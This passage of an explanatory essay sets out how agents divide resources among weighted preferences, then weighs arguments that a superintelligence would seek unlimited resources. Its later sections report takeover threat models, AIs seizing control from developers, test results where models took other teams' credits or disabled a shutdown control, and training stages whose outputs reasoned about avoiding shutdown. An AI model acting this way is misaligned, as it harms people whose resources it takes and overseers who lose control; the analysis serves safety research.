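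In 2004, Samuel McClure and colleagues looked for a similar division in the brain by scanning 14 people as they chose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones, worth $5 to $40. The ventral striatum and parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, which respond to reward, were more active when one of the rewards was available that day. Lateral prefrontal and parietal areas were active whatever the delay, and were relatively more active when people chose to wait. McClure and colleagues inferred that an impatient system competes with a patient one.

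Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher disputed this in 2007. They offered people $20 immediately or a larger sum after a delay of up to six months, and used each person's choices to estimate how much the delayed sums were worth to them. If the reward areas belonged to an impatient system, their activity should have fallen faster with delay than the person's own valuations did. Instead, it followed those valuations closely, in patient and impatient people alike. In a further experiment in 2010, activity in these areas reflected the value of delayed rewards even when no immediate reward was available, and people did not reliably make the reversals predicted by a model with two discount rates.

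These results are evidence against separate valuation systems for immediate and delayed rewards, but they don't show that people have fixed weights. A brain area that represents one overall value might be adding up sub-preferences whose weights change from moment to moment.

A study of dieters by Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel (2009) comes closer to measuring the weights. The 37 participants rated foods for taste and for health, then chose between each food and a neutral one while in a brain scanner. The researchers compared 19 people who often turned down tasty but unhealthy food with 18 who rarely did. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflected how tasty the food was in both groups, but reflected how healthy it was only in the group with more self-control. An area in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active when that group resisted temptation. These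 results fit a single valuation in which some people give health more weight than others do.

*Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* describes a looser arrangement, based on a model of the basal ganglia, a part of the brain involved in selecting actions. Different systems submit "bids" for different actions, and the strongest bid suppresses the others. For example, a diner's hunger keeps her eating until two velociraptors charge in through the window. Her fear then produces a stronger bid, and she runs. On this account, each bid's weight depends on how important the concern behind it is in the situation, and some bids have so much weight that they work almost like vetoes.

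But the diner would also run if her weight on staying alive were fixed, because running is now much more likely to save her life. To show that the weights have changed, an experiment has to keep the options and their expected results the same. Hare, Rangel and Jonathan Malmaud did roughly this in 2011 by asking people to think about healthiness before choosing among the same foods. People then chose healthy foods more often, and value signals in their brains responded more strongly to health. The simplest reading is that attention itself changes how much a preference counts, though the reminder may instead have brought to mind facts people would otherwise have overlooked.

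## How an agent with many preferences divides its resources

We can't tell from an agent's weights how much it will spend on each preference, even if the weights never change. A preference with 1% of the weight need not get 1% of the resources, though some people deliberately divide their money in proportion to the weights. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe Jane, who is about to give away her fortune. She should pay for deworming pills for distant children according to one moral theory, and support local soup kitchens according to another. Under their Proportionality rule, someone with x% confidence in a theory spends x% of her resources according to that theory.

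They contrast this rule with maximizing the average of how good an option is on each theory, weighted by Jane's confidence in that theory. The two rules can give very different results. Suppose Jane is 60% confident in the first theory, and on each theory every dollar to its favoured charity is equally good, no matter how many dollars she has already given. She then maximizes the average by giving everything to deworming.

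### The rule of equal marginal value

Suppose an agent has a budget B of one resource, and the utility of each sub-preference depends only on the amount x spent on it. The agent chooses the amounts, none of them negative, to maximize

w₁u₁(x₁) + w₂u₂(x₂) + … + wₙuₙ(xₙ), where x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = B.

With whole litres of oil, the solution is easy to find. Suppose that, after weighting, successive litres in the stove add 8, 5 and 2 to the agent's total utility, and successive litres in the lamp add 6, 3 and 1. The four largest gains are 8, 6, 5 and 3, so an agent with four litres should put two in the stove and two in the lamp.

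If the resource is divisible, we can ask what happens when the agent moves a tiny amount ε from use i to use j. Writing u′ for marginal value, total utility changes by about

ε × (wⱼuⱼ′(xⱼ) − wᵢuᵢ′(xᵢ)).

If the bracket is positive, the agent gains by making the move, and if it is negative, the agent gains by moving some of the resource the other way. At the best division, the bracket must therefore be zero for any two uses that both receive something. So there is a single number λ for which

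wᵢuᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ for every use that receives anything.

This λ is the extra utility the agent would get from one more unit of budget, and also the opportunity cost of putting a unit to any use. The agent allocates nothing to a use if even the first unit there would add less than λ.

Equalizing marginal values is guaranteed to give the best division only if marginal value never rises as spending grows. Suppose two uses have equal weights and each has a utility of x², where x is the amount spent on it. Dividing 10 units evenly makes the marginal values equal but gives 25 + 25 = 50, the lowest total of any division. Putting everything into one use gives 100.

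*ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) applied the rule to AI systems that write code in four stages: planning, breaking the plan into parts, writing the code and revising it. A language model estimated how fast quality would rise with spending at each stage, and an ordinary program then searched for the λ at which total spending matched the budget. With 80% of the money the system would have spent without a limit, this method kept 98.1% of the quality, compared with 94.3% when the language model chose the split directly. When the stages' qualities were multiplied instead of added, the model still did worse than the program given the same estimates. The model was GPT-4o, and newer models may do better.

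### Linear and logarithmic utility

The division depends on how quickly the marginal value of each use falls as it receives more resources. If utility is linear, marginal value stays constant, so the agent can't equalize marginal values and gives everything to the use with the highest one. If two linear uses are equally productive and have weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the first receives the whole budget. If the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, the second use receives the whole budget only if a unit of the resource achieves more than 99 times as much there as in the first. Otherwise, it receives nothing.

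Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* contains an example of such a switch. A million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill either with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as happy civilizations. Both utilities are linear, and each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of civilizations. Anyone acting alone chooses simulations. But if they all agree to create civilizations, each person gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of civilizations, which together are worth a thousand times as much to them. All the galaxies then go to the weaker preference, although nobody's weights have changed.

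With logarithmic utility, u(x) = ln x, marginal value is 1/x, so doubling the spending halves it. The rule becomes wᵢ/xᵢ = λ, or xᵢ = wᵢ/λ. Because the amounts add up to B,

xᵢ = B × wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

In this case a preference with 1% of the weight does get 1% of the resources. Its share stays the same even if each unit of the resource starts to satisfy it more. If each unit provides k units of what the preference is for, then x units give it a utility of ln(kx) = ln k + ln x, and the constant ln k doesn't affect the division. Forethought observes that people often behave like this. When they learn that some charities achieve far more per dollar than they thought, they rarely give a larger share of their income.

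Bargaining can produce the same pattern. Nash's rule maximizes the product of utilities, which is equivalent to maximizing the sum of their logarithms. So if two parts of a person each have linear utility and bargain by Nash's rule with equal power, each gets half the budget, however large it is. This gives some support to Jane's wish to split her donations, and Kaczmarek and colleagues develop a bargaining theory to justify splitting. But maximizing a weighted sum of the linear utilities gives no reason to split.

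Log x falls without limit as x approaches zero, so an agent with these utilities always gives every preference something. If each use starts with something already in place, the agent can leave some preferences with nothing. Gowers, Hill and colleagues, in *Water Filling in Communications*, divide one unit of transmitter power among three channels. A channel that gets power x carries data at a rate of log(a + x), where a is 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2. The best division gives them 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133, which brings a + x to 1.333 in every channel, like water settling at one level over an uneven floor. With only half a unit of power, the level would be 1.15. This is below the third channel's floor of 1.2, so that channel would get nothing.

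### Power utilities

Linear and logarithmic utility both belong to a family in which marginal value is x to the power −g. The number g measures curvature. The utility function is

u(x) = x¹⁻ᵍ / (1 − g), or ln x when g = 1.

Utility is linear at g = 0. At g = 0.5, doubling the spending lowers marginal value by about 29%, and at g = 2 it lowers it by 75%. *Lower Bounds for the Fair Resource Allocation Problem* (Allybokus, Avrachenkov and colleagues, 2018) uses this family of utility functions to share a network's capacity among its users. At g = 0, the network carries as much traffic as possible, regardless of who sends it. As g grows, the division approaches one that makes the smallest allocations as large as possible.

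For a single budget, the rule says that wᵢ × xᵢ⁻ᵍ = λ. Solving for xᵢ gives

xᵢ = (wᵢ/λ)^(1/g),

so the shares are proportional to wᵢ^(1/g). The table shows what the weaker of two preferences receives.

| Curvature g | Share if its weight is 0.01 and the other's is 0.99 | Share if it has a billionth of the other's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 1% | 10⁻⁹ |
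| 2 | 9.1% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 28.5% | 1.6% |

Low curvature exaggerates differences in weight and high curvature evens them out. At g = 0.5, a billionth of the weight brings about a billionth of a billionth of the budget, but at g = 2 it brings about 3 parts in 100,000. To predict how an agent will treat a preference it barely has, we therefore need to know the curvature as well as the weight. (The weights are comparable here because every function in the table has the same form and the same units.)

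Curvature also determines how the agent responds when resources become more effective at serving one preference. If each unit of the resource now achieves k times as much for that preference, the amount the agent gives it relative to the other changes by a factor of k^((1−g)/g). For k = 4, this ratio quadruples at g = 0.5, stays the same at g = 1, and halves at g = 2, where the agent moves resources to the other preference.

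### Satiable preferences

Some preferences need only a limited amount. Suppose a gardener has a budget of 100 units and cares about two things:

- **Health** has a weight of 0.99. One unit of medicine satisfies it fully, so its utility is x up to one unit and stays at 1 after that.
- **Roses** have a weight of 0.01. Their utility is linear, so the hundredth unit is worth as much as the first.

Her first unit of medicine adds 0.99 to her total utility, and any more adds nothing. Each unit spent on roses adds 0.01. She therefore spends 1 unit on medicine and 99 on roses, for a total utility of 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.98. If she divided her budget in proportion to the weights, she would spend 99 units on medicine and 1 on roses. Her total would be only 0.99 + 0.01 = 1.00, because 98 of the units spent on medicine would add nothing.

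Even if the weight on roses were one in a billion, she would spend 99 units on them, because she has nothing else she wants to spend the money on. In this example, the weights determine what she buys first, and the limit on medicine determines how much she spends on each.

If we swap the weights, so that health has 0.01 and roses have 0.99, she buys no medicine. Spending a unit on medicine would add 0.01, but spending it on roses adds 0.99. She still buys none if her budget grows to a billion units, even though medicine would then take up only a billionth of it. A satiable preference is not necessarily satisfied just because satisfying it would take a tiny part of the budget.

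Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe a case that seems to support the opposite conclusion. A social planner cares mostly about consumers, who want cheap meat, and a little about animal welfare. She permits factory farming while the economy is small and discourages it once the economy is large enough. If the economy becomes extremely large, how much she cares about animals may not matter, as long as she cares at least a tiny bit.

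The example works if extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. Suppose consumption has a weight of 0.99 and logarithmic utility, while animal welfare has a weight of 0.01 and needs one unit. With a budget of 99 or less, an extra unit of consumption is worth at least 0.01, so the animals get nothing. With 100 or more, the planner pays for their welfare in full. If the weight on animals were one in a billion, she would do so once the budget passed about a billion. But if the utility of consumption were linear, as it is for the gardener's roses, extra consumption would never become less valuable, and she would never pay for the animals' welfare.

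An agent can also stop putting more money toward a preference before it is fully satisfied. In a second example from Forethought, the utility of $x spent on basic goods is √x, which always rises with x, while each dollar spent on simulations adds 0.025 to utility. The marginal value of spending on basics is 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025 at $400. A person with $10,000 therefore spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on simulations, and a dictator with $100 trillion would also spend only $400 on basics.

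### When the whole sum is insatiable

The diver's preferences include a satiable one for oxygen and a hard-to-satisfy one for a better world. According to *Can the AI be satisfied*, adding the two together gives an insatiable set of preferences. Even when every satiable preference is fully satisfied, the agent can raise the total by spending one more unit of resources on the insatiable preference. This holds at any budget, so the agent always gains from more resources.

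The argument requires that the insatiable preference have a positive weight, that extra resources be of some use to it, and that spending them help it more than it harms another preference. The third condition can fail. Suppose an agent puts a weight of 0.99 on a goal with logarithmic utility, which always increases with more resources, but dislikes disturbing its surroundings and loses 0.01 for every unit it uses. After x units, the goal's marginal value is 0.99/x, which falls to 0.01 at x = 99, so the agent stops there even if it has a thousand units. If the goal were linear and worth 0.02 per unit, the agent would use everything.

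If the sum contains finitely many preferences and all of them are satiable, the agent needs no more resources than their limits added together. But a preference can look satiable when it is not. *Can the AI be satisfied* mentions goals that an agent is never certain it has achieved. Suppose each unit of resources spent on guarding a treasure halves the chance of losing it. Ten units cut that chance to about a thousandth of what it was, and an eleventh would halve it again. The agent will spend everything it has on guards unless something else is worth more.

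How insatiable preferences divide a growing budget depends on how quickly their marginal values fall. Two preferences with logarithmic utility each get a constant share, whatever the budget. When the curvatures of the utility functions differ, the preference whose marginal value falls most slowly gradually gets most of the budget. For example, if an agent maximizes √x + ln y, where x and y are the amounts spent on each preference, the marginal values are equal when y = 2√x. The logarithmic preference then gets about 18% of a budget of 100 but only 0.2% of a budget of a million, although the amount it receives rises from about 18 units to about 2,000.

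### Uses that help or hinder each other

So far, each unit has served only one preference. But a unit of fuel burned in an open fire gives both light and warmth. The marginal value of such a use is the sum of its effects on every preference, each multiplied by that preference's weight. Suppose light has a weight of 0.6 and warmth 0.4, and utilities are linear. A unit gives 1 of light in a lamp, 1 of warmth in a stove, and 0.7 of each in an open fire. The lamp scores 0.6, the stove 0.4 and the fire 0.7, so the agent burns all its fuel in the fire, even though the lamp gives more light and the stove more warmth. Since every unit then serves both preferences, it no longer makes much sense to ask what share of the fuel went to light.

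When there are several resources, a preference competes only with others that need the same resources. Allybokus and colleagues prove that in networks with logarithmic utility, each connection gets at least a minimum fraction of the capacity it would have alone. That fraction is the connection's weight divided by the total weight of all connections that share a link with it, including itself. Applied to a single agent, this means that if two preferences with 1% of the weight each are the only ones that need copper, and they need nothing else, each gets half the copper.

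Spending on one preference can also cancel out spending on another. In another case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is torn between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If she divides her money equally between a fertility programme and a contraception programme, she achieves nothing. Bed nets against malaria have some value on both theories, though less than each theory's preferred programme. Suppose a unit spent on either programme is worth 1 on one theory and −1 on the other, while a unit spent on nets is worth 0.3 on both. If w is the weight of the stronger theory, a unit spent on its programme is worth w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1 overall, compared with 0.3 for nets. Jane should therefore put everything into nets unless w is above 0.65.

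Splitting resources between preferences can do harm. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine giraffes trapped in one mineshaft and canaries in another as the water rises. There are enough bricks to protect one shaft, but partly blocking both would wash debris into them and kill every animal. Someone torn between two views of how much canaries matter should not divide the bricks, because both views rank that option last. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of the two views' values, with positive weights, would therefore never choose it.

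An agent may also want to leave something alone. Leaving a forest standing is one possible use of its timber, and it has an opportunity cost like any other use. Suppose a landowner gains 0.01 for each hectare she fells and 0.02 for each hectare she leaves untouched, up to ten untouched hectares. She leaves ten hectares standing and fells the rest.

But we can't use the marginal rule if the forest is worth something to her only when all ten hectares are untouched. Sparing the first hectare then achieves nothing by itself, so we have to compare totals. Felling all ten would bring her 0.1, so she spares the forest if leaving it untouched is worth more than that to her, and otherwise she fells all of it.

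### Inferring preferences from spending

An observer who looks only at where most of an agent's resources go can badly misjudge the agent. Suppose a neighbour sees that the gardener, with her original weights, spends 99 of her 100 units on roses, and concludes that she wants only roses. The unit she spends on medicine would then be a waste. Another neighbour, who has heard her say that health matters far more to her than roses, thinks the roses are the waste. Both neighbours judge her by a utility function that omits one of her preferences. By her own utility function, she can't do better by moving a single unit.

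Even an observer who sees all her spending can't infer the weights from it. Suppose a second gardener has logarithmic utility for both goods, with a weight of 0.01 on medicine and 0.99 on roses. With 100 units, she also spends 1 on medicine and 99 on roses, although her weights are the reverse of the first gardener's. At other budgets the two behave differently:

| Budget | First gardener: medicine, roses | Second gardener: medicine, roses |
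|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.99 |
| 10 | 1, 9 | 0.1, 9.9 |
| 100 | 1, 99 | 1, 99 |
| 1,000 | 1, 999 | 10, 990 |

If both gardeners lost 99% of their money, the first would give up all her roses to keep her medicine, while the second would give up 99% of each. Someone who had seen them only with 100 units would have no reason to expect this difference.

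## Why a superintelligence might use all the resources it can reach

The two gardeners have different preferences, but both spend all their money at every budget in the table, and both would accept more. An observer could have predicted this without knowing their weights. Some researchers make a similar prediction about a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including planning. It might have nearly any final goal, according to the orthogonality thesis, but these researchers expect it to seek matter and energy whatever the goal is.

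### Different goals, the same resources

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013) describes a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. The robot therefore has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, although neither is part of its utility function. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and expects an agent to act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

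The same goal gives the robot a reason to use resources efficiently. It spends resources once to get a better search algorithm, which then helps it in every later game. It also gains by dividing resources among its parts so that an extra unit would be equally valuable in each. Saving a joule is worth as much to the robot as acquiring one. Leaving usable energy untapped would be a waste by its own utility function.

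Bostrom generalized the argument as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some things make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He argues that a superintelligence would have uses for more resources than the computers needed to run its own mind. With advanced technology, it could turn basic matter and energy into almost anything it wanted, including backups and defences. Acquiring matter and energy would also become easier. If the agent could build a spacecraft that copies itself from the materials it finds, a single launch could eventually settle much of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could then use distant stars to power its calculations about how best to arrange and protect that planet.

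An impatient agent might still keep expanding. Suppose launching a probe uses 1 unit of resources and brings back 5 units after ten years, and the agent discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 a year. At launch, the return is worth 5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.74 units, which is more than the 1 unit used, so the launch is worthwhile. A launch a century from now matters far less to the agent today, but it is also worthwhile because discounting shrinks the resources used and the resources returned by the same factor.

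Bostrom allows exceptions. An agent may not find expansion worthwhile if spaceflight takes a lot of resources, and one that starts late may find that rivals have taken everything within reach. His argument is strongest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals.

According to Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an agent will use every joule it can reach if, for every plan, another plan uses one more joule and has a higher expected utility. The goals of making paperclips and building a happy civilization across many galaxies both seem to meet this condition. So does the goal of keeping one button pressed for as long as possible, because the agent could always build a stronger fortress around the button.

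A rational agent will pass up a strategy that is better than doing nothing if it has a better alternative. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but she won't buy it if someone else sells one for $400. So to predict that agents will acquire resources, we have to believe that, for most goals, no plan without acquisition would work better. According to Arbital, this belief is reasonable for something as general as matter and energy, but less so for a specific method such as mining with pickaxes.

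Arbital also suggests what "most goals" could mean. We would list every utility function that fits in a program of 20 to 1,000 bits, discard those that are impractical to compute, and check whether at least 90% of the rest favour the strategy. The result would describe possible goals rather than the goals that developers will actually produce. Arbital acknowledges this and says that developers might deliberately build an AI with a limited task and a penalty for its impact on the world.

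### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, proved a version of the claim. Their model divides the universe into regions, and the agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities for each region's final state. Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region and can extract more resources from it than it spends there. If the surplus lets the agent do better elsewhere than it could without that region's resources, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. The same holds if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the difference in utility between the region's best and worst final states.

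They illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Each 1 adds its region's weight to the agent's utility. Suppose one region, the farm, has a weight of 1 and contains four 0s, and another, the park, contains two 0s and two 1s.

| Weight of the park | Utility if the agent burns the whole park | Utility if it spares the park's 1s | What it does |
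|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | Burns the whole park |
| 0.2 | 4 | 3.4 | Burns the whole park |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4.2 | Burns the 0s and spares the 1s |

Burning the whole park gives the agent enough resources for four 1s on the farm. If it spares the park's 1s, it has to burn one of the farm's bits and ends up with three. With a weight of 0.2 on the park, the agent therefore burns all of it, but with a weight of 0.6 it keeps the park's 1s and burns the rest.

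The proof assumes that the agent finds the best strategy and cares only about the final state of the world. An agent that objected to burning bits regardless of the result would not fit the model.

### One insatiable preference is enough

A superintelligence may not have a single simple goal like making paperclips. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to have many strange preferences, but they don't find this reassuring. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI that can mostly satisfy its goals with the energy from one nuclear power plant. They argue that it would still prefer to use all the universe's remaining resources if it had any one of these:

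- a preference that it can never fully satisfy
- a goal that it is never certain it has achieved
- something that it wants to defend until the end of time, for example against aliens who might arrive in millions of years.

Even an AI that wanted only to paint a particular car red could spend more energy checking the paint and stopping anyone from repainting the car blue.

This argument is stronger for an AI with more preferences. If each of 50 preferences independently has a 5% chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one is insatiable is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Even if all of an AI's preferences are satiable, it might need a whole galaxy to satisfy them.

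The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws almost the opposite lesson from agents with many goals. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. So power's usefulness for most goals does not imply that most agents will pursue it. Thorstad finds that the leading arguments don't justify the further claim that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

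Each preference we add to an AI might be insatiable, but it might also be a scruple like Thorstad's. An agent with even one insatiable preference has reason to keep acquiring resources unless its scruples rule out every source. Thorstad won't rob a bank, but he is happy to earn a salary. An AI with similar scruples might leave people's property alone, perhaps including the sunlight that falls on Earth, and still use every uninhabited star. His objection is therefore stronger against the prediction that an AI would take resources from people than against the prediction that it would keep acquiring resources.

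Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in instrumental convergence but that it may not predict much. We can't always say which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know its goals. For example, if an agent must choose between a copper mine and a library, the better choice depends on what it wants to do. Tarsney thinks the idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, since an agent that could have both the mine and the library wouldn't have to choose.

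### When an agent stops spending

The case of the uncertain goal shows exactly what would make an agent stop. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and an agent that spends x units of resources succeeds with probability

1 − 1/x.

It has a 90% chance of success with 10 units, 99.9% with 1,000 and 99.9999% with a million. One more unit always raises the probability, by

1/x − 1/(x + 1) = 1/(x(x + 1)).

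If the agent is indifferent to leftover resources, it uses everything it has, even though its utility can never exceed 1. Bostrom describes such an agent, which wants to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it keeps checking that there really are 32, because each check makes it slightly more certain and it has no better use for its resources.

Now suppose the agent values each *unused* unit at one millionth. The 1,000th unit raises its chance of success by 1/999,000, which is slightly more than a millionth, so it uses that unit. The next would add only 1/1,001,000, which is slightly less, so it stops at 1,000. It would stop there whether it had ten thousand units or ten trillion. In general, an agent that values unused units at v each stops at about 1/√v. If v were a million times smaller, the agent would use a million units instead of a thousand.

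The agent shows this restraint only if it values leaving alone the units it doesn't spend on certainty. If those units are worth a millionth each because it can turn them into paperclips, it will spend 1,000 units on certainty and the rest on paperclips.

Greater intelligence changes how much an agent achieves with each unit of resources, but its utility function determines whether it ever has a reason to stop using more. Suppose a cleverer agent finds methods that cut the chance of failure to 1/(100x) when it uses x units. If it values each unused unit at a millionth of the value of success, it now stops at 100 units, with a 99.99% chance of success. If it is indifferent to unused units, it still uses everything.

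### Utility functions with a narrower reach

The agents discussed so far care only about the state of the world they bring about. A utility function can also cover the agent's actions, the history of events or a limited domain.

Suppose a trading program can make a profit of 10 legally or 100 by fraud. If its utility is its profit, it chooses fraud. If its utility is its profit when all its trades have been legal, and 0 otherwise, it trades legally. It still maximizes expected utility and has no exploitable circular preferences. But the rule limits only its methods, so it may still try to make as much money as it legally can.

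A deadline also limits how many resources an agent can use. An agent that cares only whether a litre of oil reaches a neighbour by dusk has no use for fuel that arrives at midnight. Restricting the agent's actions to a narrow domain can limit its resource use too. Ordinary chess programs choose only among legal moves, and they beat every human player without seeking outside resources. Omohundro's robot is dangerous because it can act anywhere in the world and cares only about winning.

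So even if an agent did need a utility function to avoid dominated choices, it would not need one that makes it seek unlimited resources. The conclusion that AI systems will seek unlimited resources requires a further premise about the goals they will have.

Such a premise could come from training. Results are often easier to score than actions. A bank can calculate a trader's profit every evening, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was fraudulent. An AI that developers reward for profit might learn to care about profit and not about the law. Developers could have another model judge each action, or train a second trader to imitate the first except when the first breaks the law. This might roughly double the cost of training. It would also be too late if the first trader were a superintelligence that had already escaped their control.

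Thorstad accepts that training can produce the wrong goals. In one of his examples, developers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. But he expects such crude mistakes to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model said it would not, because its goal would be to save lives without unnecessary harm. This shows that it understood what people want from a cure, but it is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do. In the experiment with writing tasks, models' stated preferences among outcomes did not predict how hard they worked.

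Competition between companies is a separate premise. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can we just make it lazy?* that companies won't build lazy AI, because customers want their requests carried out well. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* adds that passivity is in tension with usefulness. The argument seems right about effort, but it doesn't follow that companies want AI systems with unlimited goals. A customer may want an agent to work on her code all night without wanting it to take over her neighbour's servers. In ordinary commerce, companies therefore have some reason to limit their systems' goals. This reason would weaken if companies were racing to build a superintelligence, or if people gave AI systems authority over larger parts of the economy.

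### Lazy agents and their successors

Developers could perhaps build an AI that stops when a result is good enough, but that AI might still build a maximizer. In 1956, Herbert Simon suggested that agents could *satisfice*, accepting any plan that passes a threshold instead of looking for the best one. Suppose an AI accepts any plan with at least a 99% chance of success. It could do the job itself with a 99.5% chance of success, or build a maximizer that would have a 99.999% chance. Both plans pass, so the rule gives it no reason to avoid building the maximizer.

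Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI to a very lazy person who finds an easy way to create a hard-working servant. They also doubt that people who seem unambitious would turn down large changes that took no effort. They ask people who say they have no vast ambitions whether they would use a reliable genie to wipe out malaria. They think many people seem easily satisfied because they lack low-effort ways to get more.

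The certainty example suggests an answer to the problem of the servant. Delegation is attractive to an agent that minds only its *own* effort. But if the agent assigns a utility of one millionth to every unused unit of resources, no matter who would use it, a successor that used a million units would lower the agent's utility by 1. That would cancel the entire gain from success, so the agent would have no reason to build such a successor.

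Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could train an AI to keep a preference like this. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they imagine a huge international effort to penalize an AI for doing too much. They predict that it would produce only "a surface patch", which would fail as the AI became able to cure cancer and began to modify itself. They think a planning mind that pushes the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than one that pushes only a little and never builds anything that pushes harder.

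This is a prediction based on an interpretation of past research, not a measurement. In the certainty example, restraint adds only one short term to the utility function, so a restrained goal need not be much more complicated to write down. But the example assumes that the agent knows what a unit is and when someone has used it. In practice, a designer would have to decide whether shading a field or warming a river counts as using it, and then train the AI to apply the same definition to plans that the designer can't follow.

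### Paying for cheap preferences

In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), the AI safety organization Redwood Research makes a more modest proposal for systems that people can still control. The paper begins with an analogy to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if it were the only way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure that people can get food honestly. An AI might likewise acquire preferences that its developers never intended but could satisfy with very few resources, such as wanting a high score from a grader. Redwood Research suggests that developers consider satisfying such preferences as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control.

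To choose the payment, developers would offer the AI lotteries, much as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. Suppose the cheap outcome it wants most has a utility of 1, and what it gets if developers catch it misbehaving has a utility of 0. The developers look for a payment that the AI likes as much as a 99% chance of the best cheap outcome. If the AI has only cheap preferences, seizing control can't be worth more than 1 to it, so it should cooperate unless its chance of seizing control is greater than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep paying. If it is 90% confident, that threshold is about 89%.

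Redwood Research says that this would not work indefinitely. Once AI systems are vastly more powerful than humanity, there is a high risk that they will take control even if their unintended preferences take few resources to satisfy. One possible reason is that an AI 99.9% sure of success would expect to gain more by seizing control than by accepting a payment worth 99% as much as success.

Preferences that take many resources to satisfy are another problem. Redwood Research imagines an AI whose preferences are 90% easy to satisfy with few resources and 10% ambitiously misaligned. Once the first part is satisfied, the AI is essentially 100% ambitiously misaligned, because only its ambitious preferences can be satisfied further. Similarly, the first gardener spends all her remaining money on roses after buying one unit of medicine.

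One difference, which Redwood Research also notes, is that the AI can still lose what it gets for cooperating. Suppose it has an easily satisfied preference with a weight of 0.9 and an ambitious one with a weight of 0.1. Seizing control would fully satisfy both, with a utility of 1 each, and a failed attempt would leave both at 0. Cooperating satisfies only the first, for a total of 0.9, so the AI rebels only if its chance of success is above 90%. If it got nothing for cooperating, it would rebel at any chance of success. But if success were worth 1,000 to the ambitious preference instead of 1, the AI would rebel at any chance above about 0.9%, even though cooperating would still get it 0.9. Rewarding cooperation therefore deters an AI with modest ambitions much better than one with vast ambitions.

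Developers would also have to identify the AI's preferences. When Redwood Research tried a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having any. In one conversation it reluctantly chose a donation to charity, and in another it declined both options. It may have had no preferences that would take few resources to satisfy, or it may have expected disapproval for admitting to any.

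### Evidence from current models

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026) tested ten language models as office assistants. Each of seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's cloud credits or disabling a shutdown control. In 1,680 trials under varied conditions, the models took the shortcut 86 times, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

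The models took shortcuts more often when these were useful. They took a forbidden shortcut in 37 of 210 trials when the official procedure could not succeed, compared with 4 of 210 when it could. They took a permitted shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it didn't help with the task. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. In one case, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took them from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished.

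These results give some support to Omohundro's premise that agents take resources when doing so helps them reach a goal. But the models were doing short tasks that the researchers had set, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

Training a model to get results might strengthen such tendencies. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model with published copies from many stages of training. They gave each copy the same 76 prompts, and another model judged whether the answers expressed reasoning aimed at, for example, avoiding shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour.

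| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Early in reinforcement learning (step 200) | 46.1% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

Reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check first raised the rate, then lowered it to well below its starting level. The exact figures are uncertain because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at the peak and 88% at the end. The test also measured what the model wrote, not its actions.

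Neither experiment tested for an insatiable preference. To do that, researchers would have to give a model a task it could finish, leave more resources within its reach, and see whether it kept collecting them.

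## Whether a superintelligence would spare Earth because the cost is small

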